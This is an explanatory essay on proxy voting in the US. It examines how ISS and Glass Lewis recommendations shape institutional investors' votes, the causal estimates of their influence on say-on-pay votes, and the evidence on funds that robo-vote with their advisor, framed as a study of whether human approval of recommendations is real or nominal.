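# When Human Approval of Machine Recommendations Becomes Automatic: Evidence from Proxy Voting

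## How a proxy advisor's recommendation becomes an investor's vote

Proxy voting lets shareholders vote at a company's meetings without attending. In the United States, most of those votes belong to institutional investors, meaning mutual funds, pension funds, endowments and the firms that manage their money. Many of these institutions pay a proxy advisor for recommendations on how to vote. The two large advisors, Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and Glass Lewis, also run software that clients use to cast their votes. Formally, the investor keeps the final say over each vote, but researchers, regulators and companies have argued for decades about how much that matters in practice.

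An index fund with shares in 3,000 companies might receive a ballot for a mid-sized manufacturer with eleven items: nine directors, the choice of auditor, and the executives' pay. The advisor's software has already filled in the recommended vote for each item (a pre-populated ballot). If nobody at the fund acts before the deadline, the platform casts the ballot as it stands (auto-submission). Someone at the fund could also submit it after a quick glance, or an analyst could spend an afternoon on the pay plan and decide that the advisor was right. The manufacturer receives the same eleven votes in all three cases.

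### Who votes, and on what

A fund's manager normally votes its shares, rather than the people whose savings are in the fund. (US securities law calls such a manager an "investment adviser", which is different from a proxy advisor.) Institutions control about 70% of the US stock market by value, according to figures collected in *The Proxy War Against Proxy Advisors* (Cappucci, 2020). Three managers of index funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold on average more than 20% of each company in the S&P 500. They cast about a quarter of the votes, because many other shareholders do not vote.

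Investment managers once followed the "Wall Street Rule", under which they either voted with management or sold the shares. The average mutual fund held 54 stocks in 1979 and 126 in 2014, and index funds can hold thousands. Ballots have also grown. The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 requires companies to hold a non-binding vote on executive pay at least once every three years, and by one estimate the law added 16,000 votes a year. Cappucci cites a 2010 letter in which TIAA-CREF, a large manager of teachers' pensions, reported handling more than 80,000 voting items a year.

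Ten minutes on each of those items would take about 13,000 hours, or seven people working full time. An hour on each would take forty people. A large firm could hire them, but it has little reason to. Suppose a better vote would add $10 million to a company's value, and a fund owns 1% of the company and charges its investors 0.1% a year. The investors would gain $100,000 and the manager would gain $100 a year in fees, but only if the fund's vote changed the outcome. Competition from index funds has also pushed fees down. Cappucci, who works for the firm that invests Harvard's endowment and opposes tighter regulation of proxy advisors, also concludes that managers have a strong incentive to underfund their own research.

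### What ISS and Glass Lewis sell

Proxy advisors spread the cost of analyzing a company's filing by having one team read it and selling the result to many clients. *Seven Questions About Proxy Advisors* (Larcker and Tayan, 2024) describes the market as essentially a duopoly, with ISS covering some 50,000 meetings worldwide and Glass Lewis serving more than 1,300 investors. A client can buy research on the company and the items up for a vote, recommendations for or against each item, and the use of a platform that receives its ballots, fills them in and submits them.

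Proxy advisors base their recommendations on written policies. ISS revises its policy every year by reviewing new issues and academic studies, surveying investors and companies, and publishing draft changes for comment before issuing a final version. Benchmark recommendations apply the advisor's own policy and are the same for every client, while custom recommendations apply rules that the client has chosen. Glass Lewis advertises its custom service in *Custom Policy for Proxy Voting* as "systematic application of your voting guidelines". Hu, Malenko and Zytnick note in *Custom Proxy Voting Advice* (2026) that Glass Lewis announced in October 2025 that it would drop benchmark recommendations.

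Nobody outside ISS seems to know whether the firm tests its policies against companies' later performance, and Larcker and Tayan could not find out. The outside studies they cite have mixed results. ISS's recommendations in contested director elections were associated with higher shareholder returns, but companies whose plans to reprice employees' stock options met ISS's criteria had lower returns and higher staff turnover than companies whose plans did not. A client who checks the advice may therefore find problems with it.

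### One ballot, from recommendation to tally

In rough outline, the manufacturer publishes a proxy statement that sets out the items to be voted on. Most shares are held in the name of a bank or broker, so the fund sends its voting instructions through intermediaries rather than directly to the company. A ballot distributor sends the fund's ballot electronically to the advisor's platform, as Glass Lewis describes in *Pass-Through Voting Platforms*. Meanwhile, the advisor's analysts apply the policy to facts from the proxy statement. If the policy opposes any director who sits on more than five boards, and one of the nine nominees sits on six, the advisor recommends a vote against that nominee and the software enters "against" on the fund's ballot.

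Glass Lewis explains in *Viewpoint Voting Technology* that fund staff can use its platform to filter meetings, assign them to colleagues and set email alerts. An attentive fund might read about the meetings where the advisor opposes management and change a vote or two, while an inattentive fund can do nothing. Once a person releases the ballot or the auto-submission date arrives, the platform sends the votes back to the distributor. The votes end up with a vote tabulator, who determines the outcome, according to a 2010 fact sheet from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. The tabulator counts shares, and the count does not show whether anyone at the fund considered the merits of a vote.

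### How voting became a duty

A manager short of time could simply leave dull ballots blank. Two regulators gave managers reasons not to.

In the late 1980s, chief executives wrote to one another for support against shareholder proposals on poison pills, devices that make a hostile takeover ruinously expensive. Their companies' pension plans could vote on such proposals because they held other companies' shares. Professional fund managers also had a conflict of interest, because they wanted pension business from the companies whose ballots they voted. Robert Monks and Nell Minow describe this in *Proxy Voting by ERISA Fiduciaries* (2020), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance. Both are committed advocates of shareholder voting. Monks founded ISS after running the federal pension agency, and both worked at ISS until about 1990.

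The Department of Labor responded in February 1988 with a letter to the chairman of the retirement board at Avon Products. In the Avon letter, the department took the position that managing a pension plan's shares includes voting them, so the manager has a fiduciary duty to vote in the interest of the plan's members. The department later summarised the letter in *Interpretive Bulletins Relating to the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974* (1994), explaining that accurate voting records were necessary and that a manager did not shed responsibility merely by following somebody else's directions. In a 1990 letter to Monks at ISS, the department added that whoever appoints a manager must be able to review both the manager's general voting procedure and its votes in individual cases.

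The SEC adopted a similar duty for the managers registered with it in *Proxy Voting by Investment Advisers* (2003). The rule requires managers who vote on clients' behalf to have written procedures reasonably designed to serve the clients' best interest, describe those procedures to clients, and keep records. The commission accepted that a manager might skip a vote that cost more than it was worth, such as one that required hiring a translator for a foreign company's meeting. But it added, in a footnote on conflicts of interest, that a manager who had agreed to vote for clients could not meet the duty merely by refraining from voting.

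So a manager with a conflict of interest needed an acceptable way to vote. Suppose the index fund's manager also runs the manufacturer's pension plan. It could disclose the conflict and ask its clients for consent, which is slow. It could use its own judgement, but it would then have to show that the conflict had not influenced its vote. The commission also allowed the easier option of following an independent third party's recommendations under a policy fixed in advance.

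SEC staff gave more detail in two no-action letters, in which they tell a firm how they read a rule or that they would not recommend enforcement. In *Egan-Jones Proxy Services* (2004) they wrote that an independent firm's recommendations "may cleanse the vote of the adviser's conflict" (the adviser is the manager). A proxy firm could count as independent even if it sold consulting to the companies it covered. The manager was still supposed to check that the firm was competent and impartial and to ask about payments from those companies. ISS, which had such a consulting business, then asked for a less demanding check. In *Institutional Shareholder Services, Inc* (2004) the staff agreed that a manager could examine a proxy firm's general safeguards against conflicts instead of its dealings with each company. They took no position on whether ISS's safeguards worked.

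Under the 1988 Avon letter, a manager could not discharge the duty simply by following someone else's directions, but by 2004 following a suitable third party could help prove that the manager had met it. The positions do not strictly contradict each other, because they come from different regulators under different statutes and the SEC staff still expected care in choosing the advisor. Even so, managers had more incentive to follow the advisor than to abstain or decide for themselves. Abstaining invited questions. Independent research cost money, and a manager who overrode the advisor on a conflicted vote gave up the evidence that the conflict had not influenced the vote. Following the advisor on everything was cheap and left a record, which the commission allowed the voting service to keep on the manager's behalf.

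Brian Daly, who directs the SEC's investment management division, conceded much of this in *(Re)Empowering Fiduciaries in Proxy Voting* (2026). He said the agency's past actions may have led managers to treat proxy advice as a "de facto regulatory safe harbor", and that it was slow to step in when a remedy for conflicted votes spread to ordinary ones. Daly is critical of the proxy advisors and was urging managers to rethink their voting policies. An earlier SEC commissioner, Daniel Gallagher, went further and blamed the rules for the advisors' rise, as the law firm Davis Polk reported in *Commissioner Gallagher Says SEC Rules Led to Rise of Proxy Advisory Firms*. That seems too strong, because the first proxy advisors were selling their services before the Avon letter, and Cappucci points out that larger portfolios and lower fees were already pushing managers towards them. The workload probably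 explains why managers bought advice, while the staff letters better explain why they felt safe following it.

Managers also seem to have promised more votes than the law required. Daly reports that their policies now almost universally include a commitment to vote all proxies, but the SEC did not write in 2003 that institutions must vote on every item. Larcker and Tayan themselves say that the SEC requires this, while Monks and Minow insist that pension managers are not confused about the requirement. Monks and Minow may be right, but a manager with such a policy has to vote all the ballots whatever the reason for adopting it.

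SEC staff withdrew both letters on September 13, 2018 (Harvard forum, *SEC No-Action Letters on Investment Adviser Responsibilities in Voting Client Proxies*, 2018). Lawyers at Ropes & Gray expected no practical effect at the time, because a 2014 staff bulletin with largely the same assurances stayed in force (*SEC Withdraws Two No-Action Letters Regarding Use of Proxy Advisory Firms*, 2018). The SEC has since revised its guidance and now stresses that a manager does not have to accept the authority to vote.

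### Nominal approval and real scrutiny

Approval is nominal if the approver would have signed off on any recommendation. Real scrutiny is a review that could lead the approver to reject a wrong recommendation, meaning one that the investor, by its own standards, would not have followed after a careful look. Both definitions depend on what the approver would have done with a different recommendation, which a voting record does not show.

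A fund's rate of agreement with its advisor is weak evidence of how well it catches the advisor's mistakes. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong in this sense, and c the share of those that the fund catches and overrides. If the fund never overrides a correct recommendation, it agrees with the advisor on a fraction 1 − e × c of all items. A fund agrees on 99% of items if it catches every mistake of an advisor who is wrong 1% of the time, but also if it catches one in twenty mistakes of an advisor who is wrong 20% of the time. The voting record gives only the product e × c, so it can't be used to calculate c unless e is known.

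Agreement with custom recommendations is even weaker evidence of automatic approval. A fund that wrote the five-board rule itself should accept most of the resulting recommendations, because it did its thinking when it chose the rule. Its agreement doesn't show whether anyone checks the advisor's facts or notices when the rule gives a silly answer. Disagreement doesn't prove scrutiny either. A manager who still followed the Wall Street Rule, and voted with management without reading anything, would look independent because those votes would differ from ISS's recommendations whenever ISS opposed management.

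A recommendation influences a fund's vote if the fund would have voted differently without it. This can happen through careful reading, as when the advisor's report mentions the sixth board seat and the analyst checks it and agrees. Larcker and Tayan leave open whether investors are making "informed decisions" or "blindly following" the advice. They also cite Douglas Sarro, who argues that advisors matter mainly because they direct clients' attention towards some proposals and away from others. A fund that uses advice this way examines a few votes closely and gives only nominal approval to the rest. A record of what people did before the vote went out, such as whether they submitted it by hand, would be better evidence than agreement with the advisor. So would a test using recommendations that the researcher already knows are wrong.

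Proxy advice is written policy that people and software apply at scale, not AI output. In its 2004 request to the SEC, ISS described a published manual that all its analyses and recommendations had to follow, and Glass Lewis says its research analysts source and audit the data behind its custom advice. A client can read the policy, predict many of the recommendations, and often trace a bad one to a particular rule or a mistaken fact. An AI model may make fewer or more mistakes, and they may be harder to anticipate, so voting data are a poor guide to how often a machine's recommendations deserve rejection. The data are more useful as evidence about the approver, here a professional with a legal duty, thousands of items to get through, little to gain from any one of them, and a recommendation already on the screen. Proxy advice is changing, though. In September 2026 Glass Lewis and the technology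 firm Clarity AI agreed to combine proxy research with sustainability data and AI, according to *Glass Lewis and Clarity AI merge, with Madrid as their AI centre* (Dina, 2026).

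## Executive pay votes: how many shares one recommendation moves

It is hard to observe whether investors review a proxy advisor's recommendations, but easier to observe whether the recommendations change their votes. Researchers have studied this effect most closely in the executive pay votes that Dodd–Frank requires, known as "say on pay". In 2010 and 2011, pay plans that ISS supported won 93.2% of the votes on average, and plans that it opposed won 68.9%. These figures come from a study that two finance professors published in 2016 and later sent to the SEC (Malenko and Shen, 2018).

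The 24-point gap could arise even if ISS's advice had no effect on votes. Suppose ISS opposes the ten worst pay plans out of a hundred, but no investor sees its recommendations. If investors give those ten plans 70% support and the others 94%, the gap is still 24 points. ISS made much the same argument to European regulators in 2012, when it attributed the correlation between its recommendations and votes to principles it shares with many investors.

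Choi, Fisch and Kahan (2010), in *The Power of Proxy Advisors*, list four reasons why an investor's votes might match a proxy advisor's recommendations. The same facts may persuade both of them, the investor may act on a fact it learned from the advisor's report, it may have picked the advisor because it likes the advisor's policies, or it may copy the recommendation. Choi, Fisch and Kahan count only copying as true causation, which leaves out an investor who learned the deciding fact from ISS.

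### The cutoff in ISS's guidelines

The ideal way to measure how ISS's recommendations affect votes would be to assign them at random. Malenko and Shen found something fairly close to that in ISS's guidelines. In 2010 and 2011, ISS began its review of a pay plan by comparing the company's one-year and three-year total shareholder returns (the change in share price plus dividends) with the medians for its industry. If both returns were below their medians, ISS examined the plan in depth. Otherwise it was likely to support the plan without a close look.

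The two comparisons give a single score, the larger of the company's two margins over the median. A company 2 points above the median over one year and 6 below over three years scores +2 and avoids the in-depth review. If it were instead 1 point below over one year, it would score −1 and get the review.

A company that scores −1 probably resembles one that scores +1 in most other ways. Executives would find it hard to aim just above the line, because the median depends on other companies' share prices on a particular day. Malenko and Shen also compared executives' pay, company size, profitability and ownership on either side of the line, and found no significant jump. So if companies just below the line get fewer votes, worse pay plans are probably not the reason.

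The full sample covers 2,020 pay votes at 1,932 US companies, nearly all in 2011. The main comparison uses the 403 votes at companies within 5 points of the cutoff. ISS opposed about 10% of the plans just above the cutoff and 25% of those just below, so falling below it raised the chance of a negative recommendation by 15 percentage points. The calculation of how many shares a recommendation moves has to allow for the many companies whose recommendation did not depend on the cutoff.

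Among 1,000 companies just above the cutoff, ISS opposes 100 pay plans, and among 1,000 just below it, ISS opposes 250. In this example, the upper group wins an average of 90.5% of the votes and the lower group 86.75% (both support figures are invented), a difference of 3.75 points. Only 150 companies in the lower group received a negative recommendation because of the cutoff. The other 850 would have received the same recommendation on either side, so they should not contribute to the difference. For 150 companies to lower the average of 1,000 by 3.75 points, they must have lost an average of 3.75 ÷ 0.15 = 25 points each.

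Malenko and Shen also estimated in their regressions that a negative recommendation lowers support by about 25 percentage points, or 26.6 after they controlled for more company characteristics. At a company whose shareholders cast 100 million votes, that would move about 25 million of them.

That was rarely enough to defeat a pay plan. Of the 256 plans that ISS opposed, 29 failed to win a majority. But boards react to opposition well short of a majority. In one study that Malenko and Shen cite, more than 70% of US companies with at least 30% opposition changed their pay policies afterwards.

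### How solid the 25 points are

Malenko and Shen give good evidence that the drop in support came from ISS's recommendations, not from investors using the same cutoff themselves to judge poor returns. ISS did not apply the cutoff to director elections, and support for directors did not drop there, even at the same companies' meetings in the same years. Support for pay plans also did not drop there in 2012, after ISS had abandoned the rule. Glass Lewis's recommendations did not jump at the cutoff, so its advice does not explain the result.

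The estimate's precision is less impressive. A standard statistic for how strongly the cutoff predicts ISS's recommendations is about 4.5 in the main sample, and a common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10. It exceeds 10 if the sample includes companies 7 or more points from the cutoff. Including them hardly changes the estimate, which is reassuring, but companies further from the cutoff are also less alike. With a test that allows for the weak link between the cutoff and the recommendations, the main result is significant only at the 10% level. The evidence that ISS moved a substantial share of votes therefore seems good, but the evidence is weaker that the share was 25% rather than, say, 15% or 35%.

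The estimate also applies to companies with fairly ordinary returns, where ISS's recommendation depended on whether it examined the pay plan closely. It may not hold for an outrageous pay plan that ISS would have opposed anyway.

The effect also varied with ownership. In a wider band around the cutoff, Malenko and Shen estimated it at 41 points where many institutions held small stakes and 21 points where a few held large ones. This fits the idea that small holders have little incentive to do their own research. But companies with scattered owners may differ in other ways, and comparing companies on either side of the cutoff doesn't remove those differences.

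### Why other estimates are lower

Choi and colleagues estimated a much smaller effect, 6% to 10% of votes. They studied uncontested director elections at large and mid-sized US companies in 2005 and 2006, where nominees whom ISS opposed received 20.3 points less support. The gap shrank to 13.1 points for the median director when they controlled for facts that might bother investors directly, such as a director's poor attendance, weak share returns, or a board's refusal to adopt a proposal that shareholders had approved. They regard 13.1 points as an upper limit because they could not measure everything that ISS and investors care about.

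To get below that limit, they compared institutions with individual investors, who seldom see ISS's advice. ISS's opposition was associated with a drop in support of an estimated 17.7 percentage points among institutions and 7.0 among individuals. If individuals were reacting only to the facts, and institutions would have reacted the same way without ISS, then ISS's advice caused the remaining 10.7 points of the drop among institutions. Because institutions held about 60% of the shares, those 10.7 points equal about 6.4% of all votes.

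This calculation depends heavily on individual shareholders being a good stand-in for institutions, which Choi and colleagues themselves doubted. Brokers at the time automatically cast many of their customers' votes for management. That would make individuals seem less concerned about the facts than they were, and so overstate ISS's influence.

*Retail Shareholder Participation in the Proxy Process* (Brav, Cain and Zytnick, 2021) later used better data on individuals, the voting records of nearly all US retail shareholders from 2015 to 2017. When ISS opposed management in director elections and pay votes, support for management was 50.7 percentage points lower among mutual funds and 1.8 points lower among retail shareholders. Wealthy individuals with large portfolios were no closer to the funds in this respect than other retail shareholders.

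In the earlier calculation, Choi and colleagues divided a fixed 13.1 points between institutions and individuals, so replacing their retail figure of 7.0 with 1.8 would raise their estimate from 6.4% of votes to about 11%. This is only a rough check, because the years and the mix of votes differ.

The difference between 51 points and 2 still doesn't measure ISS's effect. Brav and colleagues found that retail shareholders respond strongly to a company's recent share returns, which anyone can look up. A fund analyst might object to a severance clause on page 60 of the proxy statement without any help from ISS, while few individuals would read it. The 51 points also apply only to mutual funds' votes. If mutual funds cast half the votes and nobody else reacted to ISS, total support would fall by about 25 points.

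The British estimate lies in between. *Better not to vote than to vote in ignorance* (Gosling, 2020) describes an analysis of UK pay votes from 2015 to 2017 by PwC, the consulting firm where Gosling then worked. When ISS opposed a pay plan, an average of 33% of votes went against it, and the PwC team attributed 10 to 15 percentage points of that to ISS. The team compared how the same institutions voted at companies where they were among the ten largest shareholders and at companies where they were not. At the median, 20% of the top ten voted against a plan that ISS opposed, compared with 35% of the smaller holders.

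The idea is that an institution does its own research where it has a lot at stake and relies on ISS elsewhere. But a large holder may also like the management better. Brav and colleagues found that individuals backed management more often at companies where they owned more. If the same is true of institutions, some of the British gap would have nothing to do with ISS. On the other hand, the comparison misses any influence ISS has on large and small holders alike.

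The difference between pay votes and director elections can't fully explain why the estimates differ. Malenko and Shen cite a study by Bach and Metzger that used another natural experiment and estimated that ISS's effect on director elections was also 25 points. They also cite a study by Ertimur, Ferri and Oesch of pay votes from the same period as their own, which estimated a range from 5.7 to 25 points. The low end is based on the assumptions that every institution with more than 5% of a company votes independently of ISS, and that investors who do their own research reach the same conclusions on average, whatever their size.

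The studies' estimates differ partly because they count different votes. Controlling for a director's attendance excludes from ISS's estimated influence the votes of investors who learned about attendance from its report. The cutoff comparison includes every vote that changed because of ISS, whether the investor read the full report or only the recommendation. The cutoff study is the most convincing of these on how many pay votes ISS moved, because it doesn't need one group of investors to stand in for another, but it covers only one type of vote in two years.

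### Figures since 2020

Nobody can repeat the cutoff study on recent votes, because ISS dropped the rule in 2012. Larcker and Tayan say proxy advisors have also removed their recommendations from the databases that academics used. The evidence for recent years is mostly the raw gap, which consultants publish. In 2010–2011 the raw gap happened to be close to the causal estimate, but it may not be now.

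The consultancy Willis Towers Watson reported a gap of 29 points in 2020 and 35 in early 2021 for the roughly 3,000 companies in the Russell 3000 index, according to *ISS Vote Recommendation Impact* (2021). Morrison's *Say on Pay* (2026) notes that a rival firm, Semler Brossy, put the gap at 23 points by 2025, or 27 for the larger companies in the S&P 500. Teneo's *Staying Alive* (2026) gives S&P 500 gaps of 33, 28, 26 and 28 points for 2023 to 2026.

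Teneo, which advises companies, saw no sign of waning influence in 2026, while Semler Brossy's *The 2026 Proxy Season in Progress* (2026), on the Harvard forum, described a gradual decline over five years. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Teneo mainly compared 2026 with 2025, when the gap was at its lowest in four years.

The raw gap can also change even if investors' voting habits stay the same. ISS opposed 36 pay plans at S&P 500 companies in 2026, and those plans won an average of 64.9% of the votes. *2026 Say-on-Pay Results*, also on the Harvard forum, reports that a third of these companies had a controlling shareholder or concentrated ownership, and that their plans averaged about 81%. That implies an average of about 57% at the other 24. If ISS opposed plans at fewer such controlled companies next year, the gap would widen and its advice would seem more powerful.

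*Failed Say on Pay*, on the Harvard forum, covers companies that lost their pay votes in 2022. Support fell by 54 points where ISS had switched from support to opposition, and by 15 points where it had also opposed the plan the year before. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of ISS's switch. The first group started at 88% support and the second at 53%, and since the sample contains only companies that ended up losing, the first group was bound to show the bigger fall. Its pay plans may also have become worse, which would explain both the drop in support and ISS's switch.

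### Moved votes and unreviewed votes

The number of votes an ISS recommendation moves doesn't show how many votes went unreviewed. Suppose ISS opposes a pay plan and support drops by 25 points. Funds with 25% of the votes might have submitted whatever ISS recommended while all the other shareholders studied the plan, in which case 25% of the votes went unreviewed. Or those funds might have read ISS's objection, checked it against the proxy statement and agreed, while all the other shareholders backed management out of habit, in which case 75% went unreviewed.

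So the effect of a recommendation sets neither a minimum nor a maximum for nominal approval, but it does limit how many votes could have come from funds that always copy ISS's benchmark recommendation on pay. Those funds would switch their votes whenever ISS switched, so they can't have cast many more votes than ISS moved, which was roughly a quarter of votes in Malenko and Shen's sample. That figure doesn't include funds that automatically follow management, Glass Lewis or their own fixed rules. Malenko and Shen caution that the moved votes need not come from investors who follow ISS blindly on everything. A fund might accept ISS's advice on pay and do its own research on other proposals.

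Malenko and Shen found that the raw gap and the causal effect were about equal, which provides a little more evidence about review. If many investors had studied the pay plans and found the same faults as ISS, the raw gap should have been clearly larger, because it would include that independent agreement. Either few investors did their own research, or their research had little to do with what ISS looked at. Malenko and Shen lean towards the second explanation because other studies suggest that large, long-term holders vote on their own information. But the causal estimate is imprecise, so the comparison is a poor basis for choosing between the two explanations.

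They also compared plans on either side of the cutoff using only those that ISS supported. Plans just below the cutoff had passed an in-depth review, while those just above it had probably received a lighter one. If the in-depth review was informative, investors who did their own research should have favored the plans that passed it. Malenko and Shen found no difference in investor support. This result is consistent with investors reading only the recommendation, but also with the in-depth review adding little.

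Researchers could look for nominal approval by collecting cases in which ISS misread a pay plan and the company published a correction before the vote, then checking which funds still voted as ISS had first recommended. It would be hard to defend a fund that repeatedly followed errors its own policy should have led it to reject. Platform records would also help if they showed whether anyone had opened the report or changed a vote before the deadline. Some fund families vote with an advisor almost every time, which at least suggests where to look.

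Asking investors how they vote takes less work. Choi and colleagues cite a survey in which 20% of public pension funds said they had delegated complete voting authority to ISS or a similar organization, so those funds had no approval step to examine. Some investors also publish reasons for their votes. *Executive compensation* (Gomtsian, 2023) analyzes the reasons given for pay votes at the UK's 100 largest listed companies from 2013 to 2021. A reason that isn't in the advisor's report would suggest that somebody at the fund had looked at the pay plan, but an analyst could repeat the report's reasons either after checking them or by just pasting them in.

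## Fund families that vote with their advisor 99% of the time

Since 2003, US mutual funds have had to disclose each of their proxy votes in an annual filing called Form N-PX. Anyone with a list of a proxy advisor's recommendations can therefore work out how often each fund agreed with them. Researchers usually classify a fund that agreed at least 99% of the time as a robo-voter, meaning one that votes as recommended without reviewing anything.

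### Stock-picking funds that relied on ISS

Iliev and Lowry (2015), in *Are Mutual Funds Active Voters?*, found that more than a quarter of funds relied almost entirely on ISS's recommendations, while others gave them little weight. Another 8% simply voted with management. According to Jadhav's (2015) digest of the paper, the study covered 2,051 funds from 234 fund families (a family is all the funds that one firm runs) between 2006 and 2010. The data contain about 2.6 million votes, most of them on directors. Iliev and Lowry left out index funds, whose managers can't choose which stocks to hold and so have less reason to care about a vote.

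Iliev and Lowry expected a fund to do its own research if the research cost little compared with what a better vote would earn. Large funds and funds in the biggest families can spread an analyst's salary over more assets. A fund that seldom trades will probably still own the stock when the effects of a vote reach the share price. These characteristics predicted which funds relied less on ISS. In an early summary on the Harvard forum, they reported that passive voters sided with ISS on 86% of contentious pay votes and 77% of contentious governance votes, compared with 15% and 19% for active voters.

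The 15% is very low. If ISS opposed management in most of those votes, the active voters mostly backed management, which a fund can also do out of habit. But some evidence suggests that they were paying attention. Jadhav notes that when ISS opposed a director, active voters followed it 46% of the time at companies where they had a small position and 26% where they had a large one. They disagreed with ISS most on issues where it opposed management at nearly every company, and looking at the particular company seems most likely to change the answer on those issues. Funds that had voted against ISS's recommendation, or had lost the vote, were also more likely to sell shares in the next quarter. A fund that sells after losing a vote probably had an opinion about the company, though it may have wanted to leave a troubled company anyway.

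The active voters also earned higher abnormal returns, meaning returns beyond what a fund's exposure to market risks would predict. Jadhav puts the difference at 0.85% a year, or $85 on a $10,000 investment.

This does not show that studying proxy statements helps a fund outperform. When a fund's vote improves a company, the share price rises for every shareholder, including the funds that copied ISS. An active voter outperforms other funds this way only if it owns more of the improved companies than they do. A firm that can afford good governance analysts can probably afford good stock analysts too, and their stock picks could explain the whole difference. The result may also be fragile, because the difference was not statistically significant in the early summary. Iliev and Lowry drew a safer conclusion at the time, that they had no evidence of active voters wasting their investors' money.

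### A third of fund families, 2% of shares

Iliev and Lowry compared funds' votes with ISS's recommendations, so a fund that followed Glass Lewis on every vote would look fairly independent. To count such funds, a researcher has to know which advisor each fund uses, and most funds don't routinely disclose that.

Chong Shu, then a doctoral student in finance, found a way to infer which advisor a fund uses from its Form N-PX. The SEC did not prescribe a layout or wording for the form, and most funds leave the filing to the company whose voting platform they use. Each platform has its own layout and phrasing. Shu (2020), in *Amendments to Exemptions from the Proxy Rules for Proxy Voting Advice*, a letter to the SEC with a working paper attached, compared BlackRock's and Putnam Investments' reports of their votes at Apple's 2019 annual meeting. BlackRock's descriptions matched those on ISS's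 website, and Putnam's matched Glass Lewis's. Funds' prospectuses, which often name the advisor, generally confirm these inferences. The method can fail if a fund uses one firm's platform but follows another's advice.

Shu and John Matsusaka, an economist at the University of Southern California, then examined more than 65 million votes that 14,582 mutual funds cast from 2008 to 2021. They summarized the results in *Should We Worry About Robo-Voting?*, on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, which Columbia Law School runs. They counted a fund family as a robo-voter in a given year if at least 99% of its votes matched its own advisor's recommendations, and they counted families that followed management separately. These are their figures for 2021:

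| Whom the family followed | Share of fund families | Share of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| ISS | 22% | 1.1% |
| Glass Lewis | 4% | 0.2% |
| Management | 6% | 0.1% |
| All robo-voters | 33% (rounded) | 1.4% |

Raising the cutoff from 99% to 99.9% lowers the total share of families that robo-vote from 33% to 20%. Glass Lewis's customers were about as likely to robo-vote as ISS's (33% versus 35%), so ISS had more robo-voters mainly because it had more customers.

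Matsusaka and Shu report that robo-voting became more common between 2009 and 2013 and has stayed roughly level since. In an earlier letter, Shu estimated that robo-voters made up 12% of ISS's customers in 2006 and 23% in 2017. The rise from 23% in 2017 to 35% in 2021 probably reflects differences between the two studies more than a real increase, because the longer series is roughly flat after 2013.

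At an SEC meeting in 2018, however, ISS's chief executive said that clients' own custom policies governed 87% of the shares it voted, and Glass Lewis's chief executive said that at least 80% of its voting was customized. A lawyer for one investment manager called the term robo-voting "a red herring". The executives' figures and the table can both be right, because the ISS figure is a percentage of shares and the 33% is a percentage of fund families. When shares are counted, one giant manager with a custom policy outweighs hundreds of small families that accept the benchmark.

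Robo-voting families are mostly small, so they have cast only around 2% of votes in recent years. If 2% of the shares moved from "for" to "against", a proposal with 51% support would fail, but a director with 95% support would still win easily. Matsusaka and Shu found that the winning margin was smaller than the robo-voters' share in less than 2% of elections. That figure probably overstates how often robo-voters were decisive, because some of them may have been on the losing side, and those that follow ISS cancel out some of those that follow management whenever the two disagree. But close elections may be the ones that matter most to a company.

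Matsusaka and Shu give two reasons to think that automatic voting is more common than their figures suggest. First, they had no data on pension funds, where they suspect it is common. Second, a fund can robo-vote on only part of its ballot. A fund that decides climate and merger votes itself but copies ISS on everything else may agree with ISS 97% of the time. It would count as an active voter even though nobody at the fund had reviewed most of its votes. They expect this partial robo-voting to spread as automation gets easier.

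Partial robo-voting would also help explain how ISS moves so many votes. Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative recommendation moved about a quarter of the votes on executive pay in 2010–2011, while the families that always followed ISS cast about 1% of votes in 2021. The years differ, and the 2021 figure covers only mutual funds, but the gap is so large that most of the votes ISS moves probably come from investors who don't always follow it.

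### Why 99% agreement is weak evidence

A fund can count as a robo-voter even if its analysts study every item on which ISS and management disagree. ISS and management recommend the same vote on about 83% of items, so they disagree on about 170 of every 1,000. If the analysts study all 170 and side with ISS on 165, the fund agrees with ISS on 830 + 165 = 995 items, or 99.5%.

A fund that always votes with management scores 83% on the same list, and one that tosses a coin on each disputed item scores about 91.5%. Agreement rates can therefore differ only a little between careful and careless funds.

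A stricter cutoff of 99.9% avoids misclassifying the careful fund, because it allows only one departure in 1,000 votes. But it can miss real robo-voters. If a researcher's database has the wrong recommendation for two items in 1,000, a fund that copied ISS on all 1,000 scores 99.8% and is counted as an active voter. About 13% of fund families in 2021 fell between the two cutoffs. Some may have been careful funds and others robo-voters with a few stray votes, but a researcher can't tell which from their agreement rates.

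Funds with few votes can also reach 99% by luck. Suppose a fund votes on 60 items, ten of them disputed, and its analysts do their own research and agree with ISS on 90% of disputed items. To reach 99%, they must agree with ISS on all ten. If their decisions are independent, the chance of that is 0.9^10, or about 35%. On 1,000 items, the same analysts could disagree with ISS on at most ten of the 170 disputed ones, which would happen only about 4% of the time. The funds in the 65-million-vote study cast more than 300 votes a year on average, so luck can't explain most of the robo-voters, but it may explain some of the smallest.

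Looking only at disputed items helps, as in Iliev and Lowry's comparison of contentious votes. The careful fund agrees with ISS on 97% of those items, while a true robo-voter agrees on 100%. The difference is still small, and a fund with views close to ISS's could reach 100% through its own judgment. Records of whether a person submitted the ballot are more direct evidence, and researchers have obtained them for Glass Lewis's platform.

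Investors that follow management are also easy to overlook. Of 713 institutions in one count, 87 followed ISS and 83 followed management, or about 12% each, although advocacy groups that count robo-voters worry mainly about the proxy advisors. But among the mutual fund families in 2021, followers of an advisor outnumbered followers of management by about four to one. The balance seems to depend a lot on which investors are counted.

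Changes in a fund family's votes after it switches advisors are better evidence of the advisor's influence than a high agreement rate alone. If a family agreed with ISS only because it shared ISS's principles, it should have agreed just as often before becoming a customer. Shu found 32 families that moved to ISS's platform and 46 that left it. Agreement with ISS on contentious director elections rose by about 22 percentage points among those that joined and fell by about 20 among those that left. Some families may have switched because their views had already changed, but that is unlikely to explain all of both shifts.

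The platform may matter too. *The proxy advisory industry*, Shu's later summary of his research, looks at investors who subscribed to both advisors and so could read both sets of recommendations. Those who voted through ISS's system agreed with ISS 13 points more often, and those who used Glass Lewis's system agreed with Glass Lewis 19 points more often. A tendency to leave pre-populated ballots unchanged would produce this pattern. But investors who trust ISS more might choose its platform for that reason, so the ballot may not explain the whole difference.

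### How buying advice can crowd out research

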